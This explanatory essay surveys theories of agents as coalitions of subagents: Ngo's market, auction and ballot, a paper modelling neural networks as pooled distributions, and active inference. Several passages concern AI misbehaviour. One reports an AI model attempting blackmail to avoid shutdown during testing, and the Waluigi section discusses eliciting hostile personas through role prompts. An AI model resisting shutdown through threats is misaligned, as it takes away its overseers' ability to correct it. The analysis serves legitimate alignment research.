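|---|---|---|
| A complete plan | No subagent could gain without another losing | Gives no guidance on new problems |
| One utility function | Meets the axioms | Inflexible, and gives no method for building it |
| A decision procedure | Flexible and practical | Subagents can manipulate it |
| An incentive-compatible procedure | Also resists manipulation | Hard to design |

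Procedures of both kinds are also hard to reason about. We can predict an expected-utility maximizer by asking what is best for its goals according to its beliefs. We can't do this for a cake-cutting rule, because the rule has no beliefs or goals, even if everyone who uses it does.

### Subagents that exaggerate

Ngo's second route begins with active inference. He sees it as an improvement on expected utility theory because it explains how an agent builds beliefs and goals from the same concepts. But he thinks it lacks a way to model strategic interaction between goals. The biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal, so any goal that can learn from experience should learn to avoid or win such conflicts.

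Ngo defines a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals within a larger generative model. The more consistency we require, the smaller the cluster, so a subagent may be anything from a whole ideology to someone's beliefs and desires about a single object. Ngo thinks many important subagents are so sophisticated that any description of them would also describe a whole human. Kulveit objected to explaining people as compositions of people, but Ngo's subagents do get simpler at lower levels. Some at the bottom handle only narrow tasks, such as picking up a cup. We can describe the cup subagent as a maximizer with a utility of 1 if it has the cup within a second, 0 if it doesn't and −10 if it knocks the cup over.

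When subagents make different predictions, active inference normally averages them, weighted by precision, and gives each subagent credit according to how confident it was. Suppose the man with the alarm clock is predicting how tired he will be at noon if he gets up at six, on a scale from 0 to 10. The part that wants to run predicts 4, the part that wants to sleep predicts 6, and both have the same precision, so the average is 5. If the running part wants the average to match its own belief, it should report 2. The sleeping part should then report 10 to bring the average back up to 6, and the running part should respond with 0. The average is 5 again, but the reports no longer carry information, and it would stay at 5 even if the running part came to believe that the answer was 3. A part could also pull the average toward its own belief by claiming too much precision.

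This criticism assumes that subagents control what they report. If the brain instead estimates each subagent's precision from its record of errors, a subagent that always reported 0 would soon lose most of its weight. That would discourage subagents from exaggerating about things the brain can check, such as tiredness, but not about which outcomes are good.

### A market for beliefs

For predictions, Ngo proposes replacing the average with a prediction market. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, so a trader who thinks the event has a 60% chance will buy at any price below 60 cents. As traders, subagents can specialize in the questions they know best and profit from inconsistent prices. If "rain" costs 60 cents and "no rain" costs 50, a trader can sell both for $1.10 and pay out only $1. Ngo points to Garrabrant's theory of induction, which models traders correcting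 a market's prices in this way.

Suppose the running part thinks there is a 30% chance that the man will be tired at noon, the sleeping part thinks 60%, and each has $50. If both bet to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, the price settles at the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs, 45 cents. If he is tired, the sleeping part finishes with $66.67 and the running part with $33.33. If neither changes its estimate, the next price will be 50 cents, because the sleeping part, which predicted better, now has more influence.

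Wentworth never identified anything that subagents in a brain could earn and lose in his market model. Ngo's market helps with this problem because subagents earn influence by predicting well. We could therefore estimate a subagent's wealth from its forecasting record, without looking at which subagent got its way.

But honesty pays reliably only for traders who are too small to move the price and have no other interest in it. In this example, the sleeping part holds half the money, and it might accept a loss to push the price up to 70 cents if a high enough price would keep the man in bed.

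### An auction for plans

Ngo points out that the market isn't enough to choose actions, even though active inference treats actions as predictions too. To go running at six, the man has to go to bed early, set the alarm, get up and find his shoes. A subagent that only expects the run can profit by predicting any one of these steps, but a subagent that wants the run needs all of them to happen. Some mechanism therefore has to give a single plan control of all the steps.

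In active inference, the plan with the lowest expected free energy gets control. Ngo says he is "pretty confused" about how this works, but he strongly suspects that it rewards exaggeration, because the plan that looks best gets full control even if it is only slightly ahead. He suggests an auction instead, an idea from BRIA, a framework by Abram Demski and others. Subagents bid for the right to carry out their plans, and the winner pays its bid and receives whatever reward the plan earns.

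Suppose the running part expects a reward of 6 from its plan and the sleeping part expects 5 from sleeping in. If they only had to state these values, the sleeping part could claim 7 and win. In the auction, it would have to pay 7 for something worth 5, so it has no reason to bid more than 5. The auction still needs someone to determine what reward the run earned, and the two parts disagree about that.

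### A ballot for values

Events eventually show who was right about the man's tiredness, but not whether running is better than sleeping. So Ngo proposes that subagents vote on values. He follows Newberry and Ord, who model moral decisions as a parliament and use *random ballot voting*. Every voter names a favourite option and one ballot is drawn at random, so each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the vote. A vote matters only if it is drawn, so a voter who can't make deals does best by naming their real favourite.

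Voters who can make deals may do better. Suppose the man's two parts have half the vote each and value his options like this:

| Option | Running part | Sleeping part |
|---|---|---|
| Run at five | 6 | −10 |
| Run at six | 10 | 0 |
| Run at half past six | 9 | 2 |
| Run at seven | 7 | 7 |
| Sleep in | 0 | 10 |

If both parts vote honestly, the man has an even chance of running at six or sleeping in, and each part has an expected payoff of 5. If both vote for a run at seven instead, each gets 7. Ngo expects repeated deals of this kind to produce coalitions within coalitions.

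Ngo acknowledges that deals also give subagents a reason to make threats. If the running part threatens to vote for five o'clock, the sleeping part's expected value without a deal falls from 5 to 0. The sleeping part would then accept a run at half past six, which is worth 2 to it and 9 to the running part. The running part therefore gains by threatening to vote for an earlier time than it wants.

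The ballot produces a probability distribution over outcomes, and Ngo suggests judging a plan by how far its results diverge from this distribution. Suppose 60% of the votes go to running and 40% to sleeping in. Under a common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a plan that guarantees running scores ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51, and one that guarantees sleeping in scores about 0.92. A plan with a 60% chance of running and a 40% chance of sleeping in scores 0, the best possible score. A single maximizer could never prefer a lottery to both of its outcomes, but this coalition does, as Alice and Bob might have.

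### Do the two routes meet?

Ngo's *coalitional agency hypothesis* is that expected-utility maximizers bargaining ideally over decision procedures would in many cases settle on something like the market, auction and ballot, so both routes would arrive at similar procedures. We could then call the market's prices the coalition's beliefs and the ballot's result its goals, which would make the procedure an agent.

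His main evidence is Andrew Critch's work on *negotiable reinforcement learning*, which studies maximizers that share control of a system but disagree about the future. On Ngo's reading, they should bet their influence on these disagreements, so that whoever predicts better ends up with more control. If the running and sleeping parts start with equal weights and the man turns out to be tired, their weights should change in proportion to the probabilities they gave that event, 0.3 for the running part and 0.6 for the sleeping part. The sleeping part then has twice the influence of the running part, just as it had twice the money in the market. This supports using a market for beliefs, but it doesn't show that bargainers would choose auctions or random ballots.

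The hypothesis is also an answer to Kulveit, who rejected theories in which agents vote and the result is only a contract. Ngo's coalition can take part in a larger coalition, at least in two of its three roles. Suppose the man has a third of the votes in his family's random ballot on how to spend Sunday. If his parts divide his vote 60 to 40 in favor of running, his vote gives running a 20% chance of winning, the same as if the parts voted in the family ballot themselves. Prices in a market of the betting parts described above combine across levels in the same way. For the auction, his parts would first have to agree on a single bid, and Ngo doesn't say how. He calls the whole theory "vague and tentative" and has asked for collaborators with strong mathematical skills.

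### Would a good merger be a single maximizer?

One reader thought the cake example misrepresents people whose utility equals the number of cakes they get. Such people care only about the average, so they should accept a deal that brings a little over twice as many cakes half the time and none otherwise. Suppose Alice and Bob have $100, and cakes will cost $5 each for one of them and $10 each for the other, with equal chances of either getting the lower price. If they split the money evenly, each can expect 7.5 cakes. If they agree to spend it all on whoever gets the lower price, that person gets 20 cakes, so each can expect 10. A group that maximizes the sum of their utilities with equal weights would do the same. If each extra cake is worth less to people than the last, maximizing a weighted sum still produces a sensible split.

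Ngo accepted all of this but replied that it fails when the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. During negotiation, each side gains by overstating how hard its cakes are to provide. Once Bob learns that his cakes are the expensive ones, he will get nothing further from the deal, so he has a strong incentive to leave it. Alice's friends could also take over the group's budget by selling it cakes for $4.99 on condition that Alice eats them. Ngo thinks these problems count as messy details in expected utility theory, but he takes them as evidence that the theory is missing something.

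Another reader argued that two AIs that merge should want to reach the *Pareto frontier*, the set of results where neither can gain without the other losing. If lotteries are available, every point on this frontier maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. So an efficient merger will produce a single maximizer, perhaps chosen by a coin toss. This is the same conclusion as that of Wentworth and Lorell's contract argument, but the reader's argument also covers gambles.

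The mathematics is right if the AIs have the same beliefs. If they don't, Critch's result applies, and in the efficient arrangement their weights keep changing as they learn who was right. Reaching the frontier also requires them to know each other's utilities, keep their promises and plan for everything that might happen. Ngo agrees that coalitions and ideal maximizers converge in the limit of perfect planning, but he expects even systems much more intelligent than humans to be far from that limit. Until then, he wants an agent to be able to reject a clever plan because an old rule of thumb predicts that it will fail, even if the rule shares no concepts with the plan.

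A critic who had heard Ngo speak at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University doubted that all of this needs subagents. The critic pointed out that basic chess programs search for good moves using fixed values for positions, without any bargaining between subagents. The critic also compared coalitions to the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small animals with specialized jobs, so well coordinated that people mistake it for a single jellyfish. The critic thought that enough pressure to perform would turn subagents into parts of a system with one purpose. Chess programs refute the claim that every agent contains subagents, but they are a weaker objection to Ngo's claim about agents that have to form new concepts, because ordinary chess programs don't form them.

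The critic also thought coalitions were unstable, because the subagents might pick a leader at random and so become a single maximizer. Ngo replied that picking a random leader is very inefficient. In the table of running times, a random leader gives each of the man's two parts an expected 5, while a run at seven would give each 7. Ngo's reply depends on there being a good compromise, and there isn't one when utilities only count cakes. Ngo granted that coalitions can collapse, as countries can fall into dictatorship, but thought that such countries tend to fall behind the others. Another participant in the discussion answered that democracies have been dominant only since about the eighteenth century, and might lose their advantage once AI can do most people's work.

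### Strategic conflict inside an active inference agent

Ngo objected that active inference can model games between agents but not games between the goals of one agent. He cautioned that his knowledge of the theory was incomplete.

Researchers have combined active inference with game theory. *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (2024) reviews models in which players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma learn good strategies, or work out from a partner's past moves whether the partner is the cooperative type. It also describes *free-energy equilibria*, which Hyland and colleagues introduced. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) explains a free-energy equilibrium as a joint policy under which every agent in an interaction minimizes its expected free energy. It warns that a game may have many equilibria, including some in which a few agents control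 the others and leave them worse off.

More recent work covers coalitions. Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* that when agents with limited rationality and information each reduce their own free energy, the stationary points of a collective free energy correspond to approximate Nash equilibria. They also derive a testable prediction that an agent's influence doesn't rise steadily with the precision of its senses. *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) presents a related framework in which any subset of the agents counts as a coalition.

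In all of these, the players are separate agents. Each has its own beliefs and minimizes its own free energy, and in the coalition framework they affect each other through a shared environment. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) does describe a game within a single agent's calculations. It shows that optimizing free energy is equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary, which can reduce the payoffs of the agent's options but incurs a growing penalty for doing so. The adversary's best strategy leaves the agent indifferent between its choices. But this adversary is a device for describing caution and doesn't represent any of the agent's own goals, so it doesn't answer Ngo.

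Kulveit's alarm game shows how separate players can reach a worse outcome than a single agent would choose. A five o'clock alarm that the man turns off is worth 1 to each of his parts, and getting up at seven is worth 3 to each. Turning the running part's four payoffs into preferred probabilities gives 0.86 to getting up at five, 0.12 to getting up at seven, 0.016 to a five o'clock alarm that he turns off and 0.006 to a seven o'clock alarm that he turns off. The sleeping part has the same probabilities with the first and last swapped. If each part minimizes its own expected free energy in a single round, and there is no information to gain, the result is a five o'clock alarm that he turns off. Each part then has a free energy of −ln 0.016, or about 4.1, although getting up at seven would give each 2.1. A single agent that minimized the sum of the two would get up at seven.

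Ngo is therefore right about the standard single-agent theory, which combines all of an agent's preferences into one distribution and finds the best plan for it. Conflict between goals can make that plan a compromise, but the theory doesn't model the goals as agents acting strategically against each other. His claim is weaker if he means that active inference has no mathematics for such conflict. We can treat the man's parts as two active inference agents that share a body, and free-energy equilibria then apply to them unchanged. That still leaves the question of how the two parts form one agent with its own beliefs and goals, which Ngo's market and ballot are meant to answer.

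### Healthy and unhealthy coalitions

Since then Ngo has written more about how larger agents treat their parts than about the mathematics. In *Well-foundedness as an organizing principle of healthy minds*, he argues that a coalition should be *well-founded* as well as *coherent*. A coalition is coherent if it acts as if it had consistent beliefs and goals, and well-founded if conflicts between its subagents don't cause conflicts inside those subagents. For example, employees of a well-founded company can carry on with their jobs during a power struggle between executives, and partners in a well-founded marriage don't try to win arguments by making each other feel guilty.

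Ngo compares two imaginary countries. In Holistan, the east is in conflict with the west. In Fractistan, the conflict is between two religious or ethnic groups who live side by side in every town. Both countries are incoherent, but Holistan could split in two or sign a peace treaty, and either way each half would still be a working society. A national agreement in Fractistan would leave people living among their former enemies.

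Ngo regards North Korea as the reverse of Holistan, very coherent but poorly founded, because repression pushes dissent down into families and private thoughts. He thinks repression makes the average result worse but reduces the risk of disaster. It can therefore make sense for someone whose career would end if they showed their feelings, though he suspects most people repress too much. Ideally, powerful subagents would make "peace treaties", promising not to exploit conflicts at lower levels. One reader objected that employees should take sides if an executive is embezzling money. Ngo doesn't yet have a precise definition of well-foundedness, so it's hard to tell whether he could allow for such cases.

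Ngo applies similar ideas to relations between people and more powerful AIs. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, he argued in a keynote talk that future beings will differ greatly in power, and that we should aim for healthy unequal relations like those between parents and children. He thinks the safest way for a strong agent to help a weak one is to increase what the weak one can do, rather than try to maximize its welfare. An agent that aimed at welfare could claim that it had to take control first. He compares ordinary humans in such a society to the "inner child" in a healthy mind, which is young and naive but looked after by the rest of the mind.

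MATS, a programme in which Ngo mentors researchers, describes him as particularly interested in how subagents form robust larger agents and how those agents change their subagents' values. His mentor page there, *Richard Ngo*, lists his mentees' recent projects. One treats a person's past, present and future selves as players whose interests partly conflict, like those of the man with the alarm clock. Another uses evolutionary models of selection at several levels to describe circuits in neural networks. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo repeats his view that the principles of agency are scale-free, and concludes that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment.

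## Neural networks as pools of probability distributions

Ngo described his market, auction and ballot only in outline. He has also worked with Su Hyeong Lee and Risi Kondor of the University of Chicago on a narrower model with proofs. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and a superagent as a distribution that combines those of its members. The three posted the paper in September 2025 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

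This model applies most directly to language models. A language model reads some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and writes by drawing a token from that distribution. It uses the same probabilities to predict text and to choose what to write. A subagent is another distribution over the same tokens, such as the one that would produce a particular author's style.

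As in active inference, the distribution also represents what the agent wants, and an outcome's utility is the logarithm of its probability. Training adjusts a neural network to raise the log-probability it gives to the token that actually comes next, so Lee and colleagues treat log-probability as the utility the network implicitly maximizes.

### Two ways to combine distributions

Suppose n subagents have distributions P₁ to Pₙ, and weights β₁ to βₙ that are not negative and sum to one. *Linear pooling* takes the weighted average of their probabilities for each outcome o:

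P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o)

This is equivalent to picking one subagent at random, in proportion to its weight, and letting it act alone. *Logarithmic pooling* raises each probability to the power of the subagent's weight and multiplies the results:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If any subagent with a positive weight gives an outcome zero probability, so does the pool. Each of these subagents therefore has something like the veto in Wentworth's committee, though a low but nonzero probability only makes an outcome less likely. Under linear pooling, an outcome can still have a positive probability in the pool when one subagent gives it zero.

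Both rules keep the pool close to its members by minimizing a weighted average of Kullback–Leibler divergences. The logarithmic pool uses the divergences from the pool to the members, and the linear pool uses those from the members to the pool. Logarithmic pooling also corresponds to taking a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and turning the sum back into probabilities.

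A language model's last layer calculates a score for each token, raises e to the power of each score and rescales the results to sum to one. If we write every token's score as a sum of several parts, the model's output is the logarithmic pool of the distributions those parts define. The same is true of most networks that choose among a fixed set of options.

Suppose the man with the alarm clock has two parts with equal weight. Both strongly favour a run at seven, but they disagree about the alternatives:

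| Outcome | Running part | Sleeping part | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run at seven | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9375 | 0.90 |
| Run at five | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.03125 | 0.05 |
| Sleep in | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.03125 | 0.05 |

With equal weights, logarithmic pooling takes the square root of the product of the two probabilities. This gives √(0.09 × 0.01) = 0.03 for a run at five and also 0.03 for sleeping in. A run at seven stays at 0.90. The three results add up to 0.96, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities in the table.

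### The welfare gap

To decide whether a subagent benefits from joining a group, Lee and colleagues define its *welfare gap*. This is the subagent's expected utility when the pool determines the outcome, minus its expected utility when its own distribution does:

Δᵢ = Σ P(o) ln Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) ln Pᵢ(o)

Acting alone, the running part has an expected utility of −0.358. The logarithmic pool raises this to −0.318, a gain of about 0.04 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). By symmetry, the sleeping part gains the same amount. The linear pool lowers each part's expected utility to −0.445, a loss of about 0.09 nats.

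Both parts gain from logarithmic pooling because each outcome they disagree about gets a low probability from one of them. The pool lowers the probability of those outcomes and shifts it to the run, which both prefer. Linear pooling leaves the run at 0.90 and raises the probability of the outcome each part likes least.

In general, Δᵢ equals the entropy of the subagent's distribution minus the entropy of the pool minus the divergence from the pool to the subagent. A subagent benefits only if the pool is more certain than it is, with entropy lower by more than that divergence.

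### Which groups can benefit

With only two outcomes, two subagents with different distributions can't form a logarithmic pool in which one gains and neither loses. If subagent i gives the first outcome a probability of xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the welfare gap simplifies to

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) × ln(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ))

A subagent gains only if the pool gives its favourite outcome a higher probability than the subagent does. The pool's probability always lies between the subagents' probabilities, so the most certain subagent loses. If one subagent gives running a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6, the pool gives it 0.79. The second subagent gains 0.08 nats and the first loses 0.25. If the subagents have opposite favourites and give running probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the pool gives it 0.5 and each subagent loses 0.42 nats.

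Linear pooling can't benefit every member, however many outcomes there are. A mixture of different distributions has more entropy than its members have on average, which reduces average welfare, and the divergence between the pool and each member reduces it further. The weighted average of the welfare gaps is therefore always negative, so at least one member must lose.

With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can make every member strictly better off. Lee and colleagues show this with a family of examples like the man's two parts, in which every member puts most of its probability on a shared default, a small amount on a private favourite and almost none on the other members' favourites. If the private favourites are unlikely enough, every member gains under any weighting that doesn't give one member all the weight.

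For some groups of subagents, no choice of weights lets every member gain. Suppose three subagents each give a different outcome a probability of 0.90 and split the rest equally between the other two outcomes. Each subagent gains only if the pool gives its favoured outcome a probability above 0.90, and at most one outcome can have a probability that high. With equal weights, the pool gives every outcome one third and each subagent loses about 1.6 nats. The man's parts all gain in the table only because they already agree on seven o'clock.

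Lee and colleagues also want to rule out trivial groups, made by copying an agent several times and altering each copy slightly. They prove that, for a fixed pool, slightly altered copies can't all gain. But the theorem does not fully exclude trivial groups, because it has an exception for alterations that, under the pool, are uncorrelated with the pool's log-probabilities. For example, if the man's parts had the distributions (0.90, 0.055, 0.045) and (0.90, 0.045, 0.055), they would be almost identical and would each still gain about 0.0003 nats.

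### Splitting a subagent

If the running part is itself a coalition, we can replace it in the pool with its own subagents. Logarithmic pooling then gives the same result as before if the new subagents split the running part's weight among themselves and their own pool matches its distribution. Kulveit and Ngo want this kind of consistency between levels from a scale-free theory.

The benefits of membership don't carry over in the same way. Suppose the running part consists of two equally weighted subagents, which we can call the strict one and the lenient one:

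| Outcome | Strict subagent | Lenient subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Run at seven | 0.908 | 0.826 |
| Run at five | 0.091 | 0.083 |
| Sleep in | 0.001 | 0.092 |

Their logarithmic pool is the running part's distribution, so the man behaves as before and the running part still gains 0.04 nats. But the lenient subagent gains about 0.25 nats and the strict one loses about 0.07, because the man sleeps in 3% of the time and the strict subagent assigns that a probability of only 0.1%.

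Lee and colleagues prove that any group in which everyone gains can lose its unanimity if someone splits a member into parts that differ enough. Identical copies always do as well as the original, and if the original gains, so do copies that differ only slightly from it. Whether a coalition is good for its members therefore depends on where we stop dividing it. For example, a company merger might benefit every department but harm some of the people in each. The model can express Kulveit's idea of a superagent being kind to its subagents, but only for one level at a time, since kindness at one level doesn't guarantee kindness at the next.

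### Luigi and Waluigi

People who work with language models have reported that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to elicit the opposite behaviour, often by asking the model to play a role. They call this the *Waluigi effect*, after the rival of the video game character Luigi. Lee and colleagues try to explain it by treating personas as subagents in a logarithmic pool, with Luigi as the benevolent persona.

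They define each persona's direction as its log-probabilities minus their average under the pool. Two personas are opposed if their directions are negatively correlated under the pool. When the weights change slightly, the pool's log-probabilities change by approximately the sum of each persona's change in weight times its direction.

If training raises Luigi's weight but allows the model's overall output to change very little, changes in other personas' weights must offset Luigi's added influence. Either a persona that shifts the output the opposite way gains weight, or another that shifts it the same way as Luigi loses some.

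We can illustrate this with a model that gives two kinds of reply, helpful and hostile. Luigi gives a helpful reply 80% of the time, Waluigi 20% and a neutral persona 50%. Their weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so the model is helpful half the time. If Luigi's weight rises to 0.2 and the model must still be helpful half the time, Waluigi's weight must also rise to 0.2, and the neutral persona's falls to 0.6. If the output can change, Waluigi's weight can stay at 0.1 while the neutral persona's falls to 0.7, and the model becomes helpful 53% of the time.

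The result therefore depends heavily on the limit on change. Lee and colleagues justify the limit in two ways. First, developers often penalize a model for straying too far from its earlier behaviour during fine-tuning, to preserve its abilities. Second, if a distribution is the pool of a group in which everyone gains, so is every distribution close enough to it, which means a small enough change keeps the group intact. But developers fine-tune a model because they want its behaviour to change, and ordinary training does not reward a network for keeping its supposed subagents better off.

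The special case that gives the theorem its name, "Waluigi emergence", also has a problem. Lee and colleagues assume that Waluigi is the only persona opposed to Luigi and that none of the others, including neutral ones, loses weight. They conclude that if the output changes little enough, Waluigi's weight must rise. But the weights always sum to one, so if Luigi gains 0.1 and only Waluigi can lose weight, Waluigi must lose at least 0.1. No change in the weights can satisfy all of these assumptions, so the conclusion never applies. The more general inequality is sound, and it applies to the example above because the neutral persona loses weight there.

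Even then, the theorem concerns the weights behind a model's normal output. The reported effect is that the right prompt brings out hostile behaviour more easily, and the theorem doesn't describe how a prompt would do this.

A second theorem supports *Waluigi shattering*, in which developers deliberately bring out the hostile persona and then suppress it. Suppose a model does something harmful 10% of the time, and developers can change its log-probabilities only by combining the directions of its existing personas. The better some combination separates harmful from harmless outcomes, the more harm they can remove with a change of a given size. Training the model to show a hostile persona gives them another direction to combine. In one possible case, a small change could reduce the rate of harm from 10% to 8.2% without the new direction, and a change of the same size could reduce it to 7.0%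 with it.

The mathematics would be the same for any new direction that helps to separate harmful from harmless outcomes, including a better version of Luigi. The comparison also leaves out the cost and risk of first teaching a model to behave badly. Developers who fine-tune a real network can change its individual weights, so they aren't limited to strengthening or weakening existing personas. The paper's appendices contain derivations and proofs, but it has no experiments and doesn't apply either theorem to a trained model.

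### What the welfare gap rewards

Under the welfare gap, any sharpening towards a subagent's favourite outcome counts as a benefit. The running part gains 0.04 nats when the chance of a run at seven rises from 0.90 to 0.9375. If the man acted on the running part's probabilities after they were squared and rescaled, he would run at seven 99% of the time and the running part would gain 0.23 nats. If he ran at seven every day, it would gain 0.25 nats, the maximum. A proof in the appendices uses this fact to show that an agent's welfare always rises when the pool is a sharper version of its own distribution, unless that distribution is uniform.

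This fits badly with the idea that the distribution describes what the agent wants. If the running part wants a five o'clock run 9% of the time, it should be most satisfied when it gets exactly that. We could measure its dissatisfaction by the divergence from the pool to its own distribution, much as Ngo judged plans by how far their results diverge from the ballot. By this measure, the logarithmic pool leaves each of the man's parts 0.04 nats worse off instead of 0.04 nats better off, and no subagent could do better than acting alone.

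The two measures differ by the entropy of the outcomes, which active inference counts as information gain when the agent observes them without error. The welfare gap keeps only the expected log-probability, so the subagents are in effect expected-utility maximizers whose utilities come from probabilities. The definition assumes that a subagent acting alone draws an outcome from its own distribution, but a maximizer would choose its favourite every time. Part of a subagent's gain from joining a group therefore corrects for this random choice, which gives it less expected utility than its favourite would.

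The appeal to training is inconclusive because training scores the whole network on the probability it assigned to the text that actually came next, while the welfare gap scores each subagent on the probability it assigns to the pool's own output. A pool that is overconfident about the world would do worse in training but could still make every subagent better off as measured by the welfare gap.

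Under this definition, a subagent also can't expect one thing and want another. Lee and colleagues show that their limit on two outcomes disappears if expectations and desires are separated. Suppose one subagent is almost sure that the man will run but wants him to sleep, and another is almost sure that he will sleep but wants him to run. With equal weights, the pool gives each outcome a probability of one half, and each subagent is better off than if its own prediction had come true. Kulveit's student who expects to fail an exam may still want to pass it, and the welfare gap can't represent her if her utilities must equal her log-probabilities.

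### Finding the parts in a network

None of these theorems locates a subagent in a real network. Lee and colleagues prove that if a distribution gives every outcome a positive probability, we can write it as a logarithmic pool of any number of different subagents, with almost any weights. We can choose all but one of the subagents arbitrarily. For example, we could claim that the man who runs at seven on 94% of days contains a part that sleeps in 98% of the time, balanced by another part with the same weight that almost always runs at seven. This claim would be empty in the same way as Dennett's attribution of beliefs to a lectern.

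Requiring every part to gain would rule out this example, since the sleepy part loses more than 4 nats. But the requirement wouldn't identify the true parts. The distributions (0.923, 0.062, 0.015) and (0.923, 0.015, 0.062) have the same logarithmic pool as the man's original two parts, and each of them also gains. Someone who saw only how often the man runs or sleeps couldn't tell which pair was the true one.

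Researchers could distinguish between the two accounts if they found a component that seemed to correspond to the sleeping part and switched it off. Under the first account, the man would then run at five on 9% of days, up from 3%, while under the second he would do so on 6%. With a language model, researchers could suppress a candidate persona's component in the same way and compare the new output with the pool of the remaining personas. Lee and colleagues don't claim to have done this. They call their analysis a theoretical baseline and say that the subagents need not match any identifiable circuit or persona in a model.

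The model also describes one token at a time, whereas most goals concern longer stretches of behaviour. A deceptive persona might write the same words as an honest one for several sentences. We could treat whole replies as the outcomes, but pooling them generally gives a different result from pooling token by token, because token-by-token pooling rescales the probabilities at every step. So we would have to decide at which scale the subagents combine.

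Shard theory had earlier explained the parts of an agent by its history of learning. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) developed the theory in *Shard Theory*, a series of posts about how people and AI systems acquire values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes a shard as an influence on decisions that is formed by reinforcement and activated by certain contexts. For instance, when someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to that moment, such as deciding to visit or telling a joke. Over time this produces a "friendship" shard that affects decisions when friends are around. A shard's influence depends on the situation, much like the weights in Sotala's model and unlike a fixed weight in a pool. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, found that this emphasis on context matches what psychologists know about conditioning,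 but objected that the theory leaves out top-down influences on learning, which may loosen the tie between values and the contexts that produced them.

### Debates inside language models

Lee and colleagues are partly motivated by Anthropic's 2025 report that its model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail engineers during testing to avoid being shut down. They suggest that the model had acquired a preference for self-preservation that later training neither rewarded nor removed. If so, the model could contain one subagent whose goal is to survive and others whose goal is to help. But a single agent would behave the same way if it usually gained most by helping but gained more by blackmail when someone threatened to shut it down. Suppressing the supposed survival subagent could help distinguish the two explanations.

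More systematic evidence comes from *reasoning models*, language models trained to write out a chain of thought before answering. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) compares the reasoning text of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with that of models without this training. The perspectives in the reasoning models' text differed much more from one another in personality and expertise. The paper calls this a "society of thought" and proposes that the models reason better because they simulate an exchange between different perspectives.

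A difference between the two kinds of model doesn't establish that the exchange helps, because reasoning models also differ from the others in their training and in how much they write. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), which discusses the same research, reports stronger evidence. The researchers prompted models to reason as a conversation between several parties, amplified this tendency, and concluded that the conversational structure accounts for the models' higher accuracy on hard problems. They also found that models became more conversational, without being trained to debate, when reinforcement learning rewarded them only for correct answers.

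This is good evidence that language models can produce several competing perspectives and that doing so is useful, but weaker evidence that they contain several subagents. A single network could produce all the voices, just as one novelist can write an argument between five characters. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* leaves open whether a model simulates a discussion directly or simulates a single mind holding a discussion with itself. The voices also take turns over many sentences, whereas the subagents in a logarithmic pool all contribute to every token. These findings therefore don't test the pooling model.

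A voice in the chain of thought would more clearly be a subagent if it had its own goals and those goals helped to predict what the model did on other occasions. For example, a voice that kept objecting to risky plans might also make the model more cautious in tasks where it wrote no debate. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the model was rewarded only for correct answers, so training favoured the voices for serving that one purpose, whatever they disagreed about. Ngo's critic at Carnegie Mellon expected subagents to end up serving the same purpose under enough pressure to perform.

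## Nested agents in active inference

Lee and colleagues' pool can be split into subagents in endlessly many ways because their theory has no rule for where one agent ends and another begins. Active inference places that boundary at a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that, once known, make the agent's inside and outside statistically independent. Karl Friston and his collaborators claim that cells, organs, organisms and groups each have such a blanket, so one definition would cover agents at every level. This is close to the scale-free theory Kulveit asked for.

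### A blanket in a small network

The idea comes from Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. A variable's Markov blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects and any other direct causes of those effects. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, use seven numbered variables as an example. Here are seven for the man with the alarm clock:

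| Variable | Direct causes | In the blanket of "he oversleeps"? |
|---|---|---|
| A film ends late | None | No |
| He goes to bed late | The film | Yes, as a cause |
| The alarm is quiet | None | Yes, as a cause |
| He oversleeps | Late bedtime, quiet alarm | |
| He skips breakfast | Oversleeping | Yes, as an effect |
| He is late for work | Oversleeping, delayed bus | Yes, as an effect |
| The bus is delayed | None | Yes, as another cause of an effect |

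Once we know when he went to bed, knowing about the film doesn't help us work out whether he overslept. The bus is in the blanket because, although it has no influence on his sleep, it affects what we can infer about his sleep from his lateness. Suppose he oversleeps on 20% of days, the bus is delayed on 20%, the two are independent, and he is late for work whenever either happens. If we know only that he was late, the chance that he overslept is 0.2/0.36, or about 56%. If we then learn that the bus was delayed, the chance falls back to 20%.

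Friston's group gets from a variable to an agent by dividing the blanket into two kinds of state. *Sensory states* affect the inside without being directly affected by it, and *active states* have the same relation to the outside. In a cell, the receptors on the membrane are sensory states and the protein filaments just beneath it are active ones.

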